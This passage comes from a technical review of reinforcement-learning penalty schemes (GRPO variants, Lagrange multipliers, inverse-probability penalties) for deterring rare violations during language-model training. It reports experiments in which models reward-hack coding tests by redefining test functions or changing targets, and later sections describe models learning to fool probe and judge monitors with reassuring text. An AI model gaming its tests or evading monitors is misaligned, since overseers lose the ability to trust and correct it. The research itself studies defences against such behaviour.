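Raising λ from 10 to 1,000 cuts the task reward's weight a hundredfold. If the overseer records several kinds of cost, raising the weight of one shrinks the weights of the others in the same way. A very severe penalty for deleting files could therefore remove almost all the effect of a milder penalty for tampering with tests, in any group that contains both.

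The shared divisor enlarges small weights just as it enlarges trivial penalties. For example, if all eight responses earn the same task reward, the cost's effective weight is 1 for any positive λ.

### Lagrange multipliers and Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues let training choose the weight. The engineer sets a limit d on how often violations may happen, and after each batch the code adjusts λ:

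λ ← max(0, λ + α × (measured violation rate − d))

where α is a step size. A weight that training adjusts like this is a Lagrange multiplier. It works like a price: it rises while violations exceed the limit and falls once they are below it. In Becker's terms, the state would keep raising the fine until crime fell to a level it had chosen in advance.

The approach is older than GRPO. *Safe RLHF*, by Dai and colleagues (2023), used it with PPO. It trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximized the helpfulness score subject to a limit on the harm score.

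Constrained GRPO standardizes the reward and the cost separately within each group and applies the weights afterwards:

A = λ_R Z_R − λ Z_C

The code keeps λ_R and λ positive and makes them add up to 1, so neither can exceed 1. If the penalty is weighted a thousand times as heavily as the task reward, its weight is about 0.999 and the task reward's is about 0.001.

The first experiment used a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava on 20% of the tiles and keep its battery charged. The lava and battery violation rates each had a limit of 1%. With separate normalization, the rates rose towards the limit, as the rule intends, and training varied less across five seeds. When the code combined the signals before normalizing them, both rates dropped almost to zero early on and stayed there, although the learned multipliers were small. In a further test with fixed weights, a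 lava weight of 0.01 nearly eliminated lava visits under the combined score. Normalization probably enlarged the small weight, since the goal reward is sparse and would have been identical within many groups.

The combined score produced fewer lava violations because it did not follow the requested balance, and the agent reached its goal less often. An overseer worried about lava might still prefer the combined score.

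The second experiment trained a model with 3 billion parameters to plan a car's path, in groups of 16. The overall score is zero for any scene with a serious violation, such as a collision the car caused or leaving the drivable area. These are the results on a difficult set of real scenes:

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 |
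| Combined first, equal weights (plain GRPO) | 89.1% | 62.5% | 0.445 |
| Combined first, weight of 0.8 on drivable area | 88.7% | 64.3% | 0.463 |
| Separate, equal weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.490 |
| Separate, weight of 0.8 on drivable area | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.623 |
| Combined first, learned multipliers | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 |
| Separate, learned multipliers | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 |
| PPO with learned multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 |

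The four rows with fixed weights are the most informative about severity. Raising the weight on the drivable area from 0.25 to 0.8 improved compliance by 1.8 percentage points when the code combined the signals before normalizing them, and by 10.4 points when it normalized each signal separately before applying the weight.

Learned multipliers made a larger difference than separate normalization. No method reached the 99% target for the drivable area. PPO avoided collisions best, and it scored slightly higher than Constrained GRPO on a second set of artificial scenes, 0.536 against 0.516.

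The third experiment used grade-school math, with short answers as the main reward and correctness as one of the constraints. At 7 billion parameters, accuracy was 88.7% with separate normalization and 73.1% with the combined score. Answers under the combined score were less than half as long. The accuracy gap was 7 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 5 points at 3 billion. In all three experiments, violations were common and the training code could detect every one, so the results are better evidence about steering a model's behavior than about rare catastrophes.

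### GDPO and its final batch step

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalizes rewards separately, but to solve a different problem. In a group of two responses, plain GRPO's advantages depend only on which total reward is higher. If one response meets neither of two goals, the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one or both. GDPO avoids this by standardizing each reward within the group, adding the weighted results, and standardizing the sums over the whole batch, which is the procedure behind TRL's `"normalize_then_sum"` option. The last step keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. Without it, some runs failed to converge.

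GDPO beat plain GRPO by modest margins in most comparisons. On a tool-calling test, averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. On AIME problems, three models trained to be both correct and brief scored 2.3 to 6.3 points higher with GDPO and exceeded the length limit less often.

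The tool-calling experiment also tested GRPO without the division by σ. Accuracy was 29.3%, but none of the answers had the correct format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the correctness reward may have outweighed the format reward. Leaving out the division preserves the size of a deliberate penalty, but also any accidental differences in scale between rewards.

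A violation can be one of GDPO's rewards, and its weight then carries the severity past the first standardization. In the example group, the lone violator's cost is 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so a weight of w turns it into −2.65w. The batch step takes much of this back. Suppose the batch has 128 groups of eight, the other 127 groups contain no caught violation, and their task advantages have a standard deviation of 1. The batch's standard deviation is then about √(1 + w²/128):

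| Weight w | Penalty before the batch step | Penalty after it | Factor by which ordinary advantages shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | −2.64 | 1.004 |
| 10 | −26.5 | −19.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | −265 | −29.7 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | −2,646 | −29.9 | 88 |

A weight of 10 keeps most of its effect. At larger weights, the penalty approaches 29.9, the ceiling for a batch of this size.

A reward's weight may have little influence on behaviour even when it reaches the gradient intact. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by less than a percentage point under either algorithm. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Brevity was so much easier to learn than correctness that the models still learned it when its weight was halved.

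Rewarding brevity only in correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. An overseer could similarly give the task reward only to responses in which it found no violation. This would prioritize avoiding violations over doing the task without using large numbers, but a response caught in a violation would lose no more than the task reward it would otherwise have earned.

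### SafeDojo and the average cost

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies Constrained GRPO's idea to robot arms that have to move objects without hitting obstacles. It trains inside a video model that predicts what each movement would look like, so that practice collisions break nothing. One network scores progress on the task and another estimates the probability of contact. The code standardizes the two scores separately in groups of 16 and computes

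A = Z_R − ηZ_C

where η is a Lagrange multiplier with a limit of 0.2 on the average predicted cost and a step size of 0.05. Unlike the weights in Constrained GRPO, η has no upper limit, and no batch step follows.

On four sets of simulated tasks, the arm finished without a collision in 53.3% of attempts, compared with 45.0% for the best of six other methods. None of those methods was plain GRPO on a summed reward. The closest comparison is from one task, where removing the safety cost lowered collision-free success from 48% to 38%. Keeping the cost but fixing its weight gave 46%, so on that task the separate safety signal mattered more than adjusting its weight.

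The rule for η suits common violations better than rare ones. If one response in a group of eight has a cost of 1 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.125, which is below the limit of 0.2, so η falls by about 0.004 in the same update that penalizes the violation. In the checkpoint that the researchers selected, the average predicted cost was 0.101. At that level, η would fall from 0.2 to zero in about 40 updates.

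Severity could still affect training through this rule. Standardizing the costs in a group removes their scale from the current advantages, but the multiplier η responds to raw costs. If the overseer recorded a cost of 1,000 for the lone violator, η would jump by 6.2. Because η can fall by at most 0.01 per update, later detected violations would count for more during roughly the next 600 updates, as would false alarms and trivial costs. *SafeDojo*'s costs are probabilities, which never exceed 1, so its experiments don't test this.

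### T²-GRPO's override

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, apply the penalty without normalizing it. They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model to care for simulated dementia patients, using ten conversations per scenario. Their algorithm, T²-GRPO, ranks the conversations on several measures of care and converts each rank to a number between −1 and 1. A safety judge then reads every conversation. If it finds a serious violation, such as agreeing that a patient should take a second dose of medication, the code replaces the conversation's advantage with the penalty, −λ, at every turn.

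They set λ = 16. By comparison, the care measures add up to at most 5 in absolute value, and plain GRPO could not give one conversation in a group of ten an advantage below −3. NeMo RL's optional override for faulty tool calls works in much the same way, but here a judgment about harm triggers the penalty.

| Method | Care quality | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
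| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO plus the override | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| T²-GRPO without the override | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The override accounts for most of the improvement in safety, cutting violations by nearly two thirds when added to GDPO and by more than two thirds in the full method. The other methods used a penalty of λ = 5 instead of 16. This doesn't disadvantage GDPO, because standardizing the safety signal on its own cancels any factor multiplying it, but plain GRPO might have done somewhat better with 16, up to its ceiling. Song and colleagues introduced the override and the larger λ together, so we can't tell from their comparison how much the size of λ mattered.

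An override also works on a group in which the overseer catches every response, where group-relative normalization would leave no gradient.

The drawback is that the advantages in a group no longer sum to zero, so they don't cancel on an opening that all the responses share. One catch therefore also makes that harmless opening less likely. This effect averages out over many samples, but when catches are rare there may not be many to average over.

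### One violation under each method

The next table shows how each method treats the example group when the violation has a weight of 1,000. The GDPO values assume the batch of 1,024 responses described above, and the T²-GRPO values assume a single ranked task reward. A missed violation has a task advantage of +0.77, as before, or +0.43 when the advantage is calculated from ranks.

| Method | Caught violation | Honest right answer | Wrong answer | Break-even checking rate |
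|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | −2.65 | +0.379 | +0.376 | 23% |
| GDPO | −29.9 | +4.29 | +4.26 | 2.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | −2.64 | +0.378 | +0.376 | 0.03% |
| *SafeDojo* | −2,645 | +379 | +377 | 0.03% |
| T²-GRPO | −1,000 | +0.43 | −0.71 | 0.04% |

Constrained GRPO gives almost the same advantages as plain GRPO in this group, but its break-even rate is far lower because it also shrinks the task reward in the other groups. Its task weight of 0.001 applies to the whole batch, and to later batches as long as the multipliers stay the same, so the reward for an uncaught violation is a thousand times smaller in all of them. Plain GRPO shrinks the task reward only in the group that contains the catch.

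Small task weights may also help with gradient clipping. In the simplified batch used earlier for gradient norms, the caught group's gradient under Constrained GRPO would have a norm of about 0.18, below the common limit of 1.0. Adam would then restore ordinary steps to roughly their usual size. With the larger numbers in the *SafeDojo* and T²-GRPO rows, the gradient would be clipped at a limit of 1.0, which Song and colleagues used.

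Only T²-GRPO leaves the wrong answers with a negative advantage. With the other methods, one caught violation still raises the advantage of every other response in the group. Under *SafeDojo*'s formula, a missed violation in the same group as a caught one would get an advantage of +379.

### Excessive caution

A model that receives heavy penalties may learn to avoid far more than the penalized behavior. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, report this in a 0.5-billion-parameter model they trained to write social media posts. Ordinary rewards ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, and a single post could receive separate penalties for copying the prompt, repetition, lack of variety and other faults. The paper gives the original maximum for the combined penalties as −0.85 in one place and −2.8 in another. The model fell back on text it had seen often, first repeating its prompts and then its standing instructions.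 Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60–75% and recommend keeping the combined maximum below half of a typical positive reward.

That rule would forbid a −1,000 penalty, but the evidence for the rule is weak. The report describes debugging in which several other things also changed, and it has no controlled comparison. The training also standardized rewards within groups and clipped advantages at ±3, so the penalties can't have overwhelmed the rewards by size alone. They probably overwhelmed them because ordinary creative posts triggered them all the time. A penalty that honest responses almost never trigger puts much less pressure on a model to retreat.

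The problem was milder in the other experiments. Adding the override to GDPO lowered care quality from 0.74 to 0.72, but this loss disappeared when the model also received feedback on each turn. In the *SafeDojo* task, raising the initial safety weight from 0.2 to 0.6 cut successful attempts from 74% to 36% and collision-free successes from 58% to 26%. The successful attempts also became less safe, with the share involving a collision rising from 22% to 28%.

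### Slow multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier can in principle make the penalty as severe as the overseer needs, but this may take a long time. Constrained GRPO adjusts its weights with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.01 in the grid experiments and 0.0001 in the mathematics runs. Starting from equal weights, reaching a ratio of 1,000 to 1 would take roughly 350 updates at the higher rate and 35,000 at the lower, with violations above the limit the whole time. If only one batch in a hundred contains a caught violation, the measured rate is zero in the other 99, and the multiplier drifts down during those batches unless the limit is also zero. An overseer that checks only some responses also has to set a lower limit, because it measures only the violations it catches.

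Another weakness of a multiplier that follows the average violation is that it carries no information about which attempts were responsible, as *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) points out. The paper's controller for a hybrid vehicle has to finish a 3,605-step trip with the battery near a target charge. After normalizing the advantages, the code subtracts K times the size of each attempt's own violation, up to a fixed maximum. It multiplies K by a constant above 1 whenever too few attempts in a batch meet the target. If that constant were 1.1, K could grow a thousandfold in 73 updates.

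Rownak and colleagues prove that once K is large enough compared with the normalized advantages, violating attempts get a lower average advantage than the others at every step of the trip. Their method met the battery target on a sustained basis in 75.4% of cases, against 27.4% for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The task is a control problem in which the code can measure the violation exactly at the end of every attempt. Each violation's size is capped, so K sets how much violations matter in general, and an extreme miss counts no more than any other miss that reaches the cap.

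## Experiments with rare checks and heavy penalties

In most of the experiments described so far, the overseer scored every response, whereas Becker's proposal combines rare checks with heavy penalties. In 2026, several research groups trained language models while checking only some of their responses. *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, by Li and colleagues, reports the most thorough tests, which varied the checking rate, the penalty and the normalization over several dozen runs.

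### A weak test and a strict one

Both tasks pair a weak programming test that the model can exploit with a strict one that it can't. The strict test runs on only some of the responses that pass the weak one, and a response that fails the strict test receives a penalty instead of its reward.

One of the two environments is a set of LeetCode programming problems that Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. The other, Countdown-Code, is a programming version of the Countdown number puzzle.

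| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Defines its own test function, which the grader then runs | Changes the target to match its own result |
| Model | Qwen3-4B, training a small set of added weights | Qwen2.5-3B, training all weights |
| Responses per step | 16 to each of 16 prompts | 8 to each of 32 prompts |
| Score for passing the weak test | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Score for an honest failure | 0.5 | 0.2 |
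| Usual score for a caught violation | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Usual share of passing responses checked | 33% | 28% |
| Violations at the start | 24.2% | 25.4% |

Under the usual penalty, the reward for a caught violation is as far below that for an honest failure as the reward for a pass is above it. Each run lasted 40 steps. The main outcome is the late violation rate, which is the share of all responses in the last ten steps that were violations. The main comparisons used three seeds, and many others used one.

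### Dividing the penalty by the checking rate

At a checking rate of 28%, a score of −0.8 for caught violations is too mild, because a violation in Countdown-Code would still earn 0.72 × 1.2 − 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.64 on average, compared with 0.2 for an honest failure.

An inverse-probability penalty corrects for the missed checks. The engineer decides what a violation should score if the overseer checked everything, here −0.8, and divides the drop from the passing score by the checking rate p:

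penalty score = 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/p

At p = 0.28 this is −5.94, so the average violation scores 0.72 × 1.2 − 0.28 × 5.94 = −0.8, the same as under a full audit.

The inverse-probability penalty is Becker's heavy fine with its expected size fixed in advance. Halving the checking rate doubles the drop in score for a caught violation, which would score −1,998.8 at one check in 1,000. Becker's condition requires only that violations bring no gain on average. If the alternative is an honest failure, a score of −2.37 for caught violations meets that condition at a 28% checking rate. Under the inverse-probability penalty, violations score one point lower on average than honest failures.

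With centred advantages, the expected gradient also matches that of a full audit, because subtracting a mean is linear. Dividing by the group's standard deviation σ makes the two gradients differ, because σ depends on how many violations the overseer happens to catch.

Li and colleagues work through a group of eight with four violations and four honest failures. If the overseer catches one violation and scores it −5.94, its normalized advantage is −2.42. The three uncaught violations get +0.59 each and the honest failures +0.17. The total push on violations, meaning the sum of their advantages divided by the group size, depends on the number caught:

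| Violations caught | Probability | Push, divided by σ | Push, centred only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9% | +0.468 | +0.250 |
| 1 | 41.8% | −0.083 | −0.196 |
| 2 | 24.4% | −0.212 | −0.643 |
| 3 | 6.3% | −0.330 | −1.089 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −0.468 | −1.536 |
| Average | | +0.016 | −0.250 |
| Full audit at −0.8 | | −0.468 | −0.250 |

Without the division, every catch lowers the push by the same 0.446, so the average push is correct. With it, the first catch lowers the push by 0.55 and each further catch lowers it by only 0.12 to 0.14, which is too little to offset the groups in which the overseer catches nobody. Training slightly encourages violations in this group, even though the average violation scores one point less than an honest failure.

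The training runs on Countdown-Code agree with this calculation. These are results from one seed each:

| Score for a caught violation | Divided by σ | Late violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| −5.94 | Yes | 19.06% |
| −5.94 | No | 0.82% |
| −2.37 | No | 14.73% |

Without division by σ, the −5.94 penalty also kept the violation rate below 1% in two more seeds. The runs without this division differ only in the severity of the penalty, and the heavier penalty removed almost all violations while the lighter one left many. This is the most direct evidence so far that severity can matter when training doesn't divide by σ. The lighter penalty is the break-even score from Becker's condition, so it discourages violations only in groups where some honest response scores better than a failure.

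When rewards are divided by their standard deviation, a much lighter penalty can work as well as a heavy one. In a LeetCode run that checked the groups with the fewest passes, scoring caught violations at −0.25 suppressed cheating as well as scoring them at −2.5.

The −5.94 penalty also worked despite gradient-norm clipping at 1.0 and the Adam optimizer, both of which limit the effect of a single caught violation. It didn't depend on a single catch, because the first batch of 256 responses contained about 65 violations and a 28% checking rate caught about 18 of them.

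### Checking the groups with the fewest passes

The violation rate depended even more on which responses the overseer checked. An uncaught violation gains most when few of its siblings pass, so Li and colleagues have the overseer check whole groups in each batch, starting with those that have the fewest passing responses, until it has used up its budget. Checking a whole group also leaves no uncaught violation in it to benefit from a sibling's penalty.

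All the LeetCode runs below divided by σ. The three that ran checks used the same 33% budget and the same penalty of −2.5:

| Responses checked | Late violation rate | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 1 |
| Single responses at random | 45.6–55.8% | 3 |
| Whole groups at random | 36.3–51.7% | 3 |
| Groups with the fewest passes | 0.0–0.2% | 3 |

Random checks barely helped, as expected at a rate below one half. Targeted checks removed nearly all cheating within about ten steps. They also used about half as many strict tests as random checks, because the budget is a share of passing responses and fewer responses pass once a model stops cheating. In Countdown-Code, one seed gave a similar contrast, with a late violation rate of 50.1% for random groups and 0.08% for targeted ones.

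Targeting works only if the penalty puts caught violations below honest failures. In another LeetCode comparison, the overseer checked eight groups at every step, choosing those with the fewest passes. The late violation rate was 46.4% when caught violations scored 0.5, the same as an honest failure, and 0.04% when they scored −2.5. With a score of 0.5, if every passing response in a group is a caught violation, all the responses in the group get equal scores and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens under Xiaomi's rule for *MiMo-V2.6*.

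Checking every passing response didn't fully replace a penalty. When caught violations scored 0.5, violation rates late in training were 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% in three seeds, compared with zero when they scored −2.5. Violations persisted at 0.5 partly because some responses defined their own test function and also solved the problem. These responses passed the strict test, so training kept rewarding the habit that produces violations.

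In runs where caught violations scored 0.5, cheating spread until more than 80% of violations were in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16. The groups with the fewest passes then held no more violations than randomly chosen groups, so targeting them had no advantage over random checks. A catastrophic response also has no particular reason to appear in a low-pass group, unless it passes a test that honest attempts fail.

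### Heavier penalties at a 10% checking rate

Targeted checks in LeetCode still worked with a budget of 20%, with violation rates late in training of 0.12% and 0.27% in two seeds. At 10% they failed, with rates of 40.2% and 45.0%. Becker's remedy would be a larger fine, so Li and colleagues lowered the score for a caught violation from −2.5 to −11.5, which put it 12 points below an honest failure instead of 3.

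The heavier penalty reduced violations temporarily. They fell to 2.0% of responses around steps 16 to 20, then rose to 10.2% in steps 36 to 40. When the run continued with a fresh optimizer, they reached 44.9% within ten more steps.

The division by σ probably explains why quadrupling the penalty did so little. Suppose a group of 16 contains one right answer, one caught violation and 14 honest failures:

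| Score for the caught violation | Its advantage | Right answer | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | −2.74 | +2.74 | 0 |
| −11.5 | −3.64 | +1.13 | +0.18 |

The heavier penalty increases the push against the violation by a third, bringing it close to the ceiling of 3.75, and cuts the right answer's reward by more than half. If every passing response in the group is a caught violation, the heavier penalty has no effect.

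Heavy penalties also made training harder to predict. For 39 runs, Li and colleagues calculated the average push on violations at the starting checkpoint and used its sign to predict whether cheating would disappear. They were right about 33. Only five runs used the −11.5 penalty, but they included four of the six wrong predictions. In two of those four, random checks on 40% of whole groups gave a very slightly negative push, and cheating persisted. Checking single responses at the same rate and penalty worked better, probably because catching one violation also reduces the advantages of uncaught violations in the same group. It suppressed cheating in one seed and left a late violation rate of 13.7% in the other.

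### Applying the correction after normalization

Severity had a lasting effect at the 10% rate when the trainer applied it after the division by σ. For each group it checked, the trainer calculated the normalized advantages with and without the strict test results and multiplied the difference by 3.1. The late violation rate fell to 0.04% in one seed. The run used 456 strict tests, compared with 801 for the unscaled run at the same rate and 1,385 for the usual 33% budget.

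The factor of 3.1 came from measurements on a fixed sample of prompts. A more general version, which Sakib and colleagues had earlier analysed without training a model, uses the probability q that the overseer checks a group:

A = A_before + (A_after − A_before)/q, if the overseer checks the group

A = A_before, otherwise

The average advantage equals A_after, the value under a full audit, for any q above zero. In the earlier group with four violations and four honest failures, each violation has an advantage of +0.94 before a check and −0.94 after one. With q = 0.28, a violation in a checked group gets 0.94 − 1.87/0.28 = −5.75, more than twice the largest magnitude that normalization would allow. A violation in an unchecked group keeps +0.94, and the average over checked and unchecked groups is −0.94.

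This correction therefore does what the inverse-probability penalty was meant to do, even with the division by σ still in place. It also cut violations in training. At a 10% rate in LeetCode, the late violation rate was 0.82% in one seed. At the usual rates, with three seeds each, late violation rates ranged from 0.12% to 3.44% in LeetCode and from 0.35% to 2.19% in Countdown-Code. The correction needs the advantages the whole group would have had under a full audit, so the overseer has to run the strict test on every passing response in a group it selects.

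### What the noise costs

Both inverse-probability methods get the average right by making a few large corrections, and their randomness seems to have lowered accuracy. On 1,000 new Countdown-Code problems, models trained with targeted checks and the ordinary −0.8 penalty scored 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points higher than models trained with the −5.94 penalty, and 8.0 to 11.5 points higher than models trained with the correction applied after normalization. All the methods checked about the same number of responses.

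Li and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the lower accuracy. The correction after normalization reproduces, on average, the update from a full audit. Aiming for that update didn't lower accuracy, since a full audit ended within about two points of the targeted checks. Leaving out the division by σ wasn't the cause either, since targeted checks did slightly better without it. Some answers from models trained with the −5.94 penalty hit the length limit, but the gap among complete answers was still 4.5 to 5.9 points.

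In one seed, more frequent checks of groups with few passes recovered 6.8 of the 8.0 points lost with the correction applied after normalization. However, the checking probabilities came from a sample with 5,250 strict-test results, more than three times as many as the training run itself used.

This noise grows quickly as checks become rarer. When the correction is applied after normalization, the variance of an advantage is (1 − q)/q times the square of the change a check would make, where q is the check rate. The multiplier is 2.6 at a check rate of 28%, 9 at 10%, and 999 at 0.1%.

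Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested Becker's trade-off more directly by keeping the expected fine constant. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 600 steps on the scores of a small reward model, using centred advantages. Randomly chosen responses instead received a more accurate score from two larger reward models. If the small model had overrated such a response by more than a set tolerance, the trainer subtracted F times the excess. F was always 1 divided by the checking rate.

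| Checking rate | F | Win rate against the starting model | Share of the reward gain that was unearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |

The win rate rose by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in the checking rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5), although in Becker's model all three fines should deter equally. The rare, severe fine halved the unearned share of the reward, which it was meant to reduce, but the responses were hardly better than without any checks.

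Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to noise. The most negative advantage was −28.7 at the 2% check rate and −7.5 at the 20% rate, so a few fined responses dominated each update. About 10% of the starting model's responses exceeded their tolerance, so a batch of 512 would at first contain about one fined response at the 2% rate and ten at the 20% rate.

More frequent checks also give the model more accurate scores to learn from, which could raise the win rate without any deterrence. A control run with 5% checks and no fine reached 68.0%, so the better scores account for about a third of the improvement at that rate. The better scores may account for more of the improvement with 20% checks, but there was no such control at that rate.

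### When partial checks are enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that an overseer needs at least some checks. The weak test gives the same scores whether the responses it accepts are right or wrong, so the overseer can't tell them apart from the training record alone. They then ask how strong a correction based on checks has to be.

Their analysis treats training as a smooth movement of the parameters along g, the gradient of the probability of passing the weak test. The correction adds a push against violations. Let h be the gradient of the probability of a violation, and let P remove any part of a vector that lies along g, so that the correction doesn't slow down learning to pass the test. If the overseer checks everything, violations become less likely when

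λ‖Ph‖² > h · g

where λ is the weight of the correction. The right-hand side is the rate at which ordinary training makes violations more likely. As in Becker's condition, the penalty has to outweigh the gain, but here both are measured by their effect on the model instead of by scores.

Partial checks are enough if penalizing the violations that the overseer checks also makes unchecked violations sufficiently less likely for as long as training lasts. This is plausible when all violations use the same trick, but less plausible for varied catastrophes, where penalizing one kind may do little to prevent another. If the overseer selects responses at random, it can estimate the right direction for the training update by dividing the penalty for each violation it catches by the probability that it would check that response. Moya and colleagues warn that small probabilities make this estimate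 so noisy that a single correction may fail to make violations less likely.

The experiment applied the method to a model with 0.5 billion parameters that had to replace digits according to given rules. The weak test checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of plain GRPO, 99.4% of responses passed the weak test but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the overseer checked every accepted response and 95.2% when it checked a quarter of them. These are averages over five seeds.

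The method did much worse in Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues found that the original rule ruined the model in one step, so they adapted it to their optimizer. With 28% of passing responses checked, the late violation rate rose to 64.8%, and leaving out the projection P lowered it to 15.2%. This suggests that the theorem's guarantee is hard to carry over to ordinary training, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because the guarantee doesn't cover the adapted version.

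### Monitors that a model can learn to fool

The strict tests in these experiments were reliable, but an overseer that watches for catastrophes may have to use a monitor that makes mistakes. The p in Becker's condition is then the probability that the monitor detects a violation. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B against such monitors on the LeetCode problems, with ten seeds per setting, groups of 16 and normalized advantages. The monitors included a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the trained model's internal activations, and a larger language model acting as a judge.

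The penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 times the 3 points for passing the tests. With a fixed penalty for each flagged response, a flagged violation would score 2.0, 0.5 or −2.5. Under the lightest penalty, a flagged violation still scores well above an honest failure, so it isn't surprising that light, infrequent penalties failed to stop the cheating. Heavier penalties suppressed cheating more often but had side effects. When the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and had double weight, 40% of runs degenerated, with the model writing only wrong answers while its activations shifted away from the pattern that the probe detects.

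Models also learned to evade the monitors. The judge's accuracy on the model's responses fell sharply during training, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training also fell. Violations increasingly came with reassuring text. A block of explanation followed the code in 5% of violations without a monitor and in 29% with the judge.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random errors. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. When errors are random, every violation has the same chance of being caught, so the expected penalty stays the same. Real monitors have blind spots, and models learn to exploit them during training. If a monitor never notices a violation, p is zero and even a very large penalty can't deter it.

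### How rare the violations were

None of these experiments involved a rare violation. Li and colleagues started with models that cheated on about a quarter of their attempts, trained them for only 40 steps, and didn't test whether cheating would return later. Their models had 3 and 4 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues and Moya and colleagues used even smaller ones. Larger models might generalize better from a few penalties, or find more varied ways to cheat.

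Rare violations and rare checks would change the problem, but these runs are too short to show how. If one response in 1,000 is a violation and the overseer checks one response in 1,000, it catches about one violation per million responses. A 40-step run by Li and colleagues produced 10,240 responses, so it would have had about a 1% chance of including a caught violation. The 600-step runs by Wang and colleagues produced 307,200 responses and would have had a 26% chance. Catching ten violations would take about ten million responses, or 39,000 steps at 256 responses per step.
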